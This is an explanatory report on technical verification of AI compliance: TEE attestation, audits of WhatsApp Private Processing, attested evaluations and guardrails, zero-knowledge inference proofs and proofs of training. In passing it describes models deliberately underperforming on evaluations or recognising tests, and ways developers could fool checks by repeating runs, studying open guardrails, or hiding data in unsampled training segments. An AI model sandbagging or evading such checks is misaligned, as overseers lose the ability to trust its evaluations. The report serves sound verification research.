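The user's phone relies on the virtual machine to check the GPU instead of checking it directly. This is reasonable as long as the measurement includes the checking software.

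The largest models need several GPUs, so the connections between GPUs need protection too. Meta notes that NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 GPU in Private Processing, does not encrypt those connections. The newer Blackwell generation does. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that attestation for several Blackwell B300 GPUs covered the processors but did not yet let a customer verify the software that manages the switches between them, or the routes that software had set.

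### The cost in speed

GPU calculations run at almost full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured a large matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from sending commands and data through the encrypted channels.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced this cost in detail on B200 GPUs. One command took 3.45 microseconds to send in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds. A text-generation program that issued about 185 commands per step should therefore lose

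185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms per step

Each step actually took 2.28 milliseconds longer, rising from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands. In an artificial test, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode when the program sent commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of two smaller models on an older GPU. It gives throughput drops of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but these are percentages of the slower, confidential speed. As percentages of normal speed, the drops are about 15 and 17.5 percent.

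| Source | Hardware | Work | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Running two models | About 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s | Running models, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s | Running models, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300s | Running models | 13–27% |
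| NVIDIA | B300s | Running one large model | 1–7.5% |

The lowest reported performance losses come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, and NVIDIA tested its own product. NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but most of the results in its own table are worse. Yin and Wang work for another vendor, Phala, but found larger losses. In one test, they recovered 57 percent of the loss by changing a single software setting, so configuration probably explains much of the difference between the reported figures.

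Faster chips may lose a larger share of their performance to encrypted transfers. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same software lost about 10 percent of its performance on a slower Blackwell GPU and about 26 percent on the B300, because the B300 ran the calculations faster but not the encrypted transfers.

A developer that attests a single safety evaluation could probably tolerate even the worst of these losses. But with a 30 percent loss, a company serving millions of users would need about 43 percent more GPUs to handle the same traffic.

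### Genuine hardware, exact software and the rule

A successful attestation is evidence that a genuine chip signed the report and that the machine started with software that has a particular hash. Compliance usually also depends on whether the software does what the rule requires, and the chip provides no evidence of that.

Suppose a rule requires an AI service to pass every user request through a safety filter. The operator's attestation shows that the server loaded version 4.2 of its program. The attestation would look the same even if a bug made version 4.2 skip very long requests, so someone still has to read and test the program to find out whether it filters every request.

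Gloria Z gives a similar example about privacy. A user runs an AI assistant in a TEE and confirms through attestation that it is exactly the right program. But the assistant sends the user's prompts to a model on another company's servers, so that company can read them. The attestation is correct, but it covers only the assistant.

The measurement also has limits as evidence of exactly which software is running. It describes how the machine started, so an intruder who takes control later may be able to change what runs without changing the measurement. It can also leave out settings that affect the program's behaviour. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for this kind of system to fail.

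For AI, the measurement or the accompanying evidence has to cover the model as well as the program that runs it. Otherwise, the operator could load a different model into the same attested server. Even a hash of the model may be inadequate. Gloria Z warns that two models with very different behaviour could have the same hash if the hashing rules do not fully specify how to arrange the model's numbers, even if the hash function itself is sound.

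Each attestation also covers only one virtual machine, and the operator may be running others beside it that nobody attests.

### Reproducible builds and release logs

A verifier can learn about a program's behaviour from its measurement only if it knows which code produced the hash. The measurement covers the binary file that the computer runs, which a build process creates from human-readable source code. Two builds of the same source often differ in small ways, for example because the build process inserts the date, so their hashes do not match.

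A reproducible build eliminates these differences. The developer fixes the exact version of every tool and library, so that anyone who builds the same source gets an identical binary. A regulator could then check the safety filter in the earlier example by

1. reading and testing the source code,
2. building it and calculating the expected measurement,
3. comparing that value with the one in the operator's attestation.

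L2BEAT used the same approach on the Lighter exchange, rebuilding contracts from their source code and comparing the results with the deployed contracts.

Many developers cannot yet reproduce their builds exactly, but they can use an outside build service, such as GitHub Actions, that signs a statement linking the source to the binary. The regulator then has to trust the build service. Gloria Z expects full reproducibility to be especially hard for AI systems, because their software is complex and often secret.

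Reproducible builds do not stop an operator from publishing one version and running another for a particular customer. A public release log makes this harder to hide if customers' devices accept only software whose hash is in the log, because the operator then has to publish the hash of every version it uses. Researchers can use the log to find versions to examine, though it cannot show that a version is safe.

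### The release log in Private Processing

Before Meta deploys a new release, it sends the hash to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that keeps the log. Cloudflare returns a signed proof, which the virtual machine includes in its attestation. The phone rejects software if the proof is missing or has expired, or if Meta has since listed the release as withdrawn. Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn versions every three hours.

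The service also makes it harder for Meta to single out a user and choose a particular server for them. When the phone requests a server, another company, Fastly, relays the request without the user's internet address.

Researchers can examine only part of what the log covers. Meta has committed to releasing the programs to eligible researchers, but it may hold a version back, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that another company has not yet disclosed. A phone can therefore accept software before outsiders can examine it. Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private and logs only their hashes. Meta says the models and instructions contain no code, which helps with a promise about privacy, but a regulator concerned with how a model behaves would need access to the model too.

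The log is also weaker than the Merkle tree logs that website certificates use. The white paper describes it as a simple log maintained by a third party, so the phone relies on Cloudflare's signature rather than a proof that entries have only been added. When auditors pointed out that this depends on one company being honest, Meta replied that an attacker would have to compromise two separate parties, and that future versions would allow cryptographic checks. The October 2026 white paper still describes the simple log.

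### What the audit found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. Six consultants with full access to the source code spent a combined 12 weeks on the review in February 2025. They assumed that attackers might include Meta staff with physical access to the machines, but they did not attempt physical attacks.

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. They also found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity:

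| Kind of gap | High-severity issues | Status after review |
|---|---|---|
| Data from outside the measurement could change how the virtual machine behaved | 2 | Resolved |
| The phone could not tell a fresh attestation from an old one | 1 | Resolved |
| The phone did not properly verify the chip's patch level | 1 | Resolved |
| The virtual machine did not verify the GPU's attestation | 1 | Resolved |
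| The phone did not check which part of the release log a proof came from | 1 | Resolved |
| Attestations did not show that the chip was in one of Meta's own machines | 1 | Partly resolved |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the software images from source | 1 | Partly resolved |

Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all of them low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) gives the same totals for the issues' status before launch. It also says that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the two high-severity issues that Meta had only partly resolved.

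The incomplete measurements are the clearest warning for compliance schemes, because the chip would have signed a valid report, and the phone would have accepted it, even if someone had changed how the software behaved. Trail of Bits concludes that developers must either measure everything the machine loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta now restricts the settings that the host can supply and measures data that it previously missed.

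Because the freshness check was missing, an attacker who had compromised one machine once could have kept using its old attestation after the break-in ended. Meta fixed this by adding the phone's random number to each report.

Meta has partly resolved two issues. It now keeps a record of its chips and publishes hashes of their certificates in Cloudflare's log, but outsiders cannot use that log to confirm that a chip is intact or came from a trustworthy source. Meta has also moved more of the system to open-source software, but when Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes, outsiders still could not reproduce the complete images.

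One unresolved low-severity issue is that the hashes of private files, such as models, did not record how the files were organised. This would matter more to a regulator than it does to WhatsApp. The audit's summary lists the issue as resolved, but its detailed review lists it as unresolved. Meta argues that these files cannot introduce unmeasured code, which addresses the privacy risk but leaves open whether the hash fully identifies a model.

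Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation and deployment, not to the basic idea of a TEE, and expects the same problems to occur in other systems. A compliance scheme would therefore need similar audits of its own, repeated as the software changes.

### Other products and proposals

Apple, Google, and a smaller company, Tinfoil, also run private AI services based on TEEs. Gloria Z says that these services and WhatsApp's are all in production and follow a similar pattern. The user's device checks an attestation and then opens an encrypted channel to the TEE, while the company provides a release log, a way to inspect the code, or both.

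The paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out design principles and does not describe a running service. It covers protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as well as users' data. The model's owner would encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine with a valid attestation. For models with dangerous capabilities, the paper suggests the owner might want to keep the weights in protected hardware from the start of training, so that even its own staff could not access them directly.

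All of these designs aim for confidentiality. Gloria Z argues that regulators could build on them, because an auditor can request an attestation much as a phone does. The attested software could also apply a required safety filter or write its own audit log. Companies already have a commercial reason to make the technology work, so a regulator would not have to persuade them to adopt something entirely new.

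Attestation is harder to rely on for an AI treaty than for private AI services because the likely attacker is different. A company selling private AI wants to protect its customers from rogue employees and intruders, and it gains from doing this well. A state that wanted to break a treaty on AI would control the chips itself and could put far more effort into defeating their protections.

EQTY Lab markets Verifiable Compute, a product aimed more directly at compliance. The company says the product uses trusted hardware from Intel and NVIDIA to produce signed certificates for steps in training and running AI models. Even if it works as described, a certificate could show which software ran but not whether that software satisfied a particular rule.

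### What NVIDIA's threat model excludes

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* identifies the main threat to its confidential computing system as someone with privileged access to the infrastructure, such as an administrator at a cloud company. The system should prevent that person from reading the model, its keys or the contents of the protected memory.

NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak information indirectly through effects such as timing. It also excludes faulty code inside the virtual machine, a malicious software image from the model provider and an application that logs its users' data. The platform operator can still refuse to run the virtual machine.

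Some of these exclusions are more serious for compliance than for privacy. NVIDIA's model relies on the model provider to choose which software to approve. An AI developer with its own data centre is the model provider, the platform operator and the party a regulator wants to check. If the developer chose the expected measurements, the attestation would show only that the developer was running the software it had chosen. The regulator would have to approve the measurements itself, after examining the code behind them.

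The developer would also have unlimited physical access to the machines. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have recently published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's platforms. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta fit its servers with protections that reveal tampering, and that it keep records of who had held each chip before it entered service.

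## Proving that a model was evaluated or a safeguard was run

Hardware attestation identifies the software on a machine. This makes it useful for safety tests, where the developer, the auditor and customers have reasons to distrust one another. The developer will not share its model's weights, because anyone with a copy could run the model. The auditor withholds its test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on the answers. Customers use the model over the internet and cannot tell whether it is the one the auditor tested.

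Auditors currently handle this through contracts and manual procedures. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a TEE into which each side loads its own secret.

### A test inside a TEE

The protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the dataset.
2. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer first has it compressed. A separate TEE receives the encrypted model, stores its weights with fewer digits (quantisation) and signs a statement that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.
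3. A fresh TEE starts for the audit and attests to its software and a new public key. The developer checks this attestation and encrypts the model so that only that TEE can read it. The auditor does the same with the test code and dataset.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the system. Only an overall score comes out.
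5. The TEE signs the result, publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.
6. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another TEE, which has downloaded the logged attestations. This TEE hashes the model and stops if the hash does not match.
7. A user sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with another attestation, which links the test to that one conversation:

attestation = Sign(H(model), prompt, reply, score)

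Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. After an accident, the car's operator could show a court that the model driving at the time was the one that had passed the audit.

The team built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, with four processor cores and no GPU. It ran a 4-bit compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (weights). The model answered 500 prompts from each of three standard tests (benchmarks). MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, XSum asks for summaries of articles, and ToxicChat contains user messages that may provoke toxic replies. The team repeated the tests without an enclave and then with a 16-bit version of the model on a GPU. The speeds and prices below are per token, the word or part of a word that a model processes at each step.

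| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 percent, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price. Most of the remaining cost came from running without a GPU. The paper says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio is for four cores without an enclave. With the enclave, it is about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price. Even that now looks pessimistic, because confidential GPUs slow down by far less than a factor of five.

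The compression step lets the developer have the small model audited and then serve the full one, on the grounds that the audit is a valid approximation. The attestation proves that the small model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, partly because they could process different lengths of text.

Users also have to trust Amazon, which both designs the enclave and runs the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makes of TEE, so that each verifier can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of those TEEs could then leak the model and the test questions.

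### A safeguard on every reply

Unlike tests, which examine a model before release, guardrails run while people are using it. These programs check an AI system's requests, replies or actions and block those that break a rule. They cost money and slow the service down, and a customer cannot see whether the operator has switched one off.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a TEE to show that a particular guardrail ran. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, which the TEE measures as it loads. The developer then adds its own agent, whose instructions stay private, and the wrapper handles everything that goes in or out. For a request x and a reply r, the TEE signs

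attestation = Sign(measurement of the wrapper, H(x, r))

The user checks the measurement against the public code, and the hash against the request and reply.

The team tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running as a Telegram chatbot. They tested two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. They tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time.

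The TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower. On ToxicChat, for example, the average time to generate a reply rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Signing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as the small one OpenClaw normally needs, but still only $0.192 an hour, or about $4.60 a day.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the result as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and 41 percent of what it flagged was safe. A harmful reply that the guardrail misses therefore still comes with a valid attestation. The guardrail also has to be open source, so a dishonest developer can study it to look for ways around it. A bug in the wrapper might let the private agent bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers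 to add only instructions, not executable code.

Llama Guard ran on a service outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each text to that service and acted on the answer. It also reached the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, through an outside service. The attestation covers neither service, so the user has to trust both.

### Other properties of models and datasets

Jin and colleagues took their attestation procedure from *Laminator* (2024), by Duddu and colleagues, which produces signed "property cards" for machine-learning models. In its general form, a TEE runs a public program f on a public input x and a secret s:

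r = f(x, s)

The attestation shows that this program produced r, without revealing s. In Proof-of-Guardrail, f is the wrapper and s is the agent. If f measures accuracy and s is a model, r is a certified accuracy score. If s is a dataset, f could count its records by country. *PAL\*M* (2026), by Chantasantitam and colleagues, extends property attestation to large generative models.

This approach works only if somebody can write f. A program can easily count records by country, but checking a rule against training on personal data requires a program that reliably recognises personal data. If that program made mistakes, the attestation would cover the wrong results too.

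### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the trusted chip. South and colleagues proposed this for evaluations in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zk-SNARKs* (2024). The developer commits to its weights, runs the model on a test set and proves that the committed weights produced the answers. A verifier can then check the score without seeing the weights. At the time, such proofs were far too slow for large language models, which is partly why Schnabl and colleagues chose TEEs.

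Costs have since fallen a long way. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains what a proof system for language models has to do. The operator must show that

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the operator did not choose. The function F must give exactly the same answer every time, but ordinary AI software does not. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order in which a GPU adds up numbers can slightly change the total. Occasionally this changes a token, and every later token may then change too. Proof systems therefore use a version of the model that works entirely in whole numbers, with a fixed rule for every rounding.

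For speed, Sable does its whole-number arithmetic modulo the prime p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion. Numbers that reach p start again from zero, so p + 5 counts as 5. A cheating operator could otherwise shift a result by exactly p and still satisfy the equations. Sable prevents this by also proving that the numbers stay within limits that keep both sides of every equation below p.

The verifier checks a randomly weighted combination of the equations instead of repeating the calculation. The operator first commits to the intermediate values, and a hash of those commitments determines the weights, so the operator cannot choose weights that would hide an error. An error in any one equation will almost certainly make the combined equation fail. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 2⁻¹⁰³ per round.

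Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the largest demonstration, a prototype called FlashProve. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU can process about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

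The speed of 110 tokens per second applies to requests in batches of 24. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds. By default, the proof covers only the one new token that follows the 1,024-token window. This suits a multiple-choice test, in which the answer is a single letter. At the batch speed, 500 such answers would take about 80 minutes on one H100 and produce 9.4 GB of proofs. FlashProve can also check every token of a longer reply, though by a looser standard. Many safety tests involve conversations much longer than 1,024 tokens, which the prototype cannot yet cover in one proof.

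Sable handles longer texts on a smaller model. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for 6.4 cents. That is about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens, less than a third of the price of running a much smaller model in the Attestable Audits enclave. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM (2024), needed 388 seconds for one inference by a model with only 7 billion parameters.

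### The model behind the proof

The whole-number version does not always produce the same output as the original model. Solberg found that the two versions chose the same next token at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve, the two disagreed at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. The effect on test scores can be small. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU.

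Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this a basic flaw because companies serve the original model, not the whole-number one. When the two disagree, an honest company cannot prove the reply it gave. Solberg answers that the company should serve the whole-number version, so that an evaluation would apply to exactly what customers use. A server built for Sable was about as fast as a common 8-bit version of the model when handling one request at a time, and ran at 79 percent of that version's speed when handling 32 at once. If the company tests the whole-number version but serves the original, the result has the same weakness as an audit of a compressed model.

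Song's own design keeps the original model and checks random samples of its work, allowing for rounding errors, but it gives a weaker guarantee. At the default setting, an operator could skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the tokens, in every reply without failing the check. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, would affect much more than half. Lowering the limit on undetected changes to 10 percent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the resources needed for a proof by a factor of 6.6. The tests so far are small, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Part of the argument that this version reveals nothing about the weights is also unresolved.

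### Choosing between hardware and proofs

| | Attestable Audits | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The TEE's maker and the software inside | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking program | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking program |
| Largest model shown | 8 billion parameters, in 4-bit form | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion |
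| Cost compared with normal use | About 48 times the price on a GPU | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
| Hides the weights from the verifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hides the test questions from the operator | Yes | No | No |

The table understates what TEEs can do, because its figures come from a prototype without a GPU. An auditor with thousands of long test questions would probably choose confidential GPUs on cost alone.

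TEEs are also better than proofs at keeping the questions secret. With a proof, the operator runs the model itself, so it has to read the questions. The auditor can require the developer to commit to a model before seeing the questions, but the developer may then train its next model on them, so the auditor needs new ones each time.

Proofs let the verifier ignore who owns the hardware. Song points out that attestation also ties the method to particular chips. Proofs have their own weak points in software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits only models whose weights are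 already public.

The difference matters most when the operator is a government. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen of them build on technology that companies already sell, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Such a state could not forge a sound proof even if it broke into its own chips, but it could run other models without producing proofs for them.

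### From a test that ran to a rule that was met

The system built by Schnabl and colleagues lets users verify that a model received a certain score on a certain test. They describe this as letting users "verify interaction with a compliant AI model", but a regulator still has to decide whether the score shows compliance, and it might not for several reasons.

The test may be a poor measure of what the rule is about. Of the three benchmarks in the prototype, MMLU and XSum measure knowledge and summarising, not safety. ToxicChat comes closer to measuring safety, but fewer than 2 percent of its messages are jailbreaks (deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards), or about nine in a sample of 500. A model could do well on it and still be jailbroken by a determined attacker. Schnabl and colleagues leave the choice of test to the auditor and the regulator, while Jin and colleagues hope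 that researchers will agree on which guardrails count as best practice. If the test is secret, outsiders will find it difficult to criticise, because only the auditor and regulator can judge whether its questions are good.

A developer might also run a test many times and publish only the best result. The prototype shows how much this could matter. The same compressed model scored 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 percent on MMLU in three different set-ups, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model picks its words. If a rule required 52 percent, the model would have passed once and failed twice. In general, if a model passes a single run with probability p, the chance of at least one pass in k runs is

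1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that passes only one time in ten would have an 88 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 runs, and each run's attestation would be genuine.

Recording the test conditions in advance helps a little. The open-source tool falsify records the measure, the pass mark, the hash of the dataset and the random seed before a test begins, and a public registry can add a timestamp. This stops a developer from lowering the pass mark or changing the seed afterwards, but not from hiding other runs. The developer can also still try many slightly different versions of the model with the same seed.

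Attestable Audits offers better protection here, although Schnabl and colleagues do not discuss repeated runs. Each audit uses a fresh TEE with a new key, so the auditor must supply the encrypted questions every time. The developer therefore cannot run the secret test alone, and the auditor knows how many times it has been run. If a result never appears in the log, the auditor can ask why. This works only if the auditor is independent of the developer and willing to report failed runs.

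Even an honest evaluation score may not apply to the product, because the same weights can behave differently with a different system prompt or tools. Ansari notes that an agent's abilities may come from the surrounding software as much as from the model. A matching hash of the weights would not reveal changes to the prompt, tools or software. Song's design therefore commits to the hidden system prompt and the token sampling rule as well as the weights.

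A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite van der Weij and colleagues, who found that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations, which would let a model hide a dangerous ability. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from training on them, but a model might still recognise a test by its style. Neither a TEE nor a proof can detect such behaviour, because the model really did give those answers.

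The best evidence against such a model would come from its behaviour in ordinary use. In Attestable Audits, every reply comes with a signed record of the model, the prompt and the test score. A user who receives a dangerous reply from a model with a good score can take that record to the regulator, and the developer cannot claim that a different model wrote it.

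## Proving how a model was trained

A signed record can show which model wrote a reply and how that model scored on a test, but some rules concern how the developer trained the model. A regulator might ban certain training data, or require a report on any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the full dataset from the finished weights, so the evidence has to come from the training itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verification of training data and proof of learning among the field's unsolved problems.

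### Weights, batches and checkpoints

Training usually starts from random weights. The software takes a small group of examples, known as a batch, and measures how badly the model predicts them. This measure is the loss. The software then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. One such update is a step:

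Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η × gradient(Wₜ₋₁, batchₜ)

W stands for all the weights, and η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the change. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The operator periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, partly so that a crash does not ruin the run.

The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment. Anyone who has the first checkpoint, the batches, the code and the settings can repeat that segment and see whether it leads to the second checkpoint, without repeating the rest of the run. Most of the methods below build on this:

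1. The operator keeps a training transcript, which consists of the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
2. It posts a Merkle root of the transcript to a record that it does not control.
3. A random draw then selects some segments.
4. The operator hands over the checkpoints and batches for those segments, with inclusion proofs.
5. The verifier re-runs the segments and compares the results with the committed checkpoints.

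The segments to be checked must be drawn after the operator has made its commitment, because an operator that knew the selection in advance could train those segments honestly and invent the others.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had two disputes in mind. In one, two parties both claim to have trained the same model. In the other, a company pays someone else to do part of its training and wants to know that they did the work. Jia and colleagues define a proof as four ordered sets:

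P = (W, I, H, A)

W contains the saved weights, I lists which examples went into each batch, H contains hashes of those examples, and A holds the settings and other details. The verifier loads a checkpoint Wₜ, repeats k steps to get its own result W′ₜ₊ₖ, and accepts the segment if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. The verifier has to calibrate δ beforehand, because it depends on the chips, the model, the data and the length of the segment.

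Jia and colleagues' verifier re-runs the Q segments with the largest updates in each epoch, rather than a random sample, because they expected a forgery to be easiest to spot there. If an epoch has S steps and each segment has k steps, the verifier repeats a fraction Qk/S of the original training. With 10,000 steps per epoch, segments of 100 steps and five checks per epoch, that fraction is 5 percent.

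Later researchers showed that a dishonest operator could pass the original scheme's checks with less work than honest training would take. Proof-of-learning was also designed to stop someone from claiming a model without paying for the computing, which is a narrower aim than a regulator's. A developer that wants to hide forbidden data has already paid for its training run, and may be willing to spend more on a false transcript.

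### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this harder case in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They want a verifier to catch any false account of the data that an operator could feasibly compute, however many resources it takes to produce.

They start by taking away the operator's choice of random numbers. Training uses random numbers for the initial weights and the order of the data, and an operator that could pick them freely might arrange them to support a false account. Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the dataset itself:

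s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples. The operator chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can train on the same data more than once. The seed s fixes both the initial weights and the data order. Changing a single character in one example completely changes the order, which makes it very hard to fit another dataset to a finished run.

Their second tool is a memorisation test. Choi and colleagues found that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it as

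memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

If the operator trained on the declared data, the model's memorisation of each segment's examples should jump at the checkpoint that follows. The verifier can check this without any training, by running the model on a 1 percent sample of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, excluding any re-running of segments.

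The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which the team trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Memorisation was clearer in the larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

| False account | What exposed it |
|---|---|
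| The operator joined two different runs together | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| The operator calculated checkpoints without training | No memorisation of the declared data |
| The operator skipped part of the declared data | Weaker memorisation, even when only 5 percent of a segment was missing |
| The operator added undeclared data to a segment | An unusually large change in the weights, then a re-run |

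The last row matters most for a ban on harmful data. The memorisation test did not detect the added data, because a verifier cannot test for examples it has never seen. A re-run did detect it, both when the team added 50 percent more web text and when it added 5 percent of computer code. But the verifier has to re-run the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. They say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

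The method also excludes reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts, because the operator cannot hash those attempts before they exist. This is a bigger gap than it was in 2023 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for their strongest models.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier draws n of them at random. Each draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so the chance of drawing at least one is

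1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the segments are false and the verifier draws 300, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. For the same chance, the verifier needs 29 draws if 10 percent of the segments are false and almost 3,000 if 0.1 percent are.

The length of the run hardly affects these numbers, so sampling suits large runs. If a run has 30,000 segments, 300 draws amount to 1 percent of the training. The GPT-2 run had only 18 segments, and a verifier who wanted a 95 percent chance of finding a single false segment would have had to repeat all 18.

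In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with measurements on three small neural networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Their trainer posts a Merkle root after every epoch, and the hash of a later blockchain block can supply the random draw. The measured detection rates roughly matched the formula. They also tried a check that takes less computation, which compares gradient statistics with those from an honest run. It caught strong tampering, but only re-running could distinguish honest runs from invented ones that reused genuine statistics.

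Each of these spot-checks took less than 1.5 seconds, but the verifier also trained a reference model, so the whole procedure cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as one retraining. A regulator could not do that for a model that cost $100 million to train. To save storage, the trainer can delete each epoch's checkpoints after that epoch's draw, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that revealing the draws gradually has a weakness. The formula assumes that the draws stay hidden until the operator has committed the whole run.

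It also assumes that the operator hands over everything the verifier draws, so a verifier has to treat missing data as a failed check. Above all, it assumes that the verifier recognises a false segment after re-running it. If the comparison catches only half of the false segments, the chance of success with 300 draws falls from 95 percent to

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78 percent

If the false segments always fall within the tolerance, no number of draws will help.

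### Why an honest re-run is inexact

Verifiers need a tolerance because of the same rounding that complicates proofs of a model's replies. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different sums for 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, adds 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

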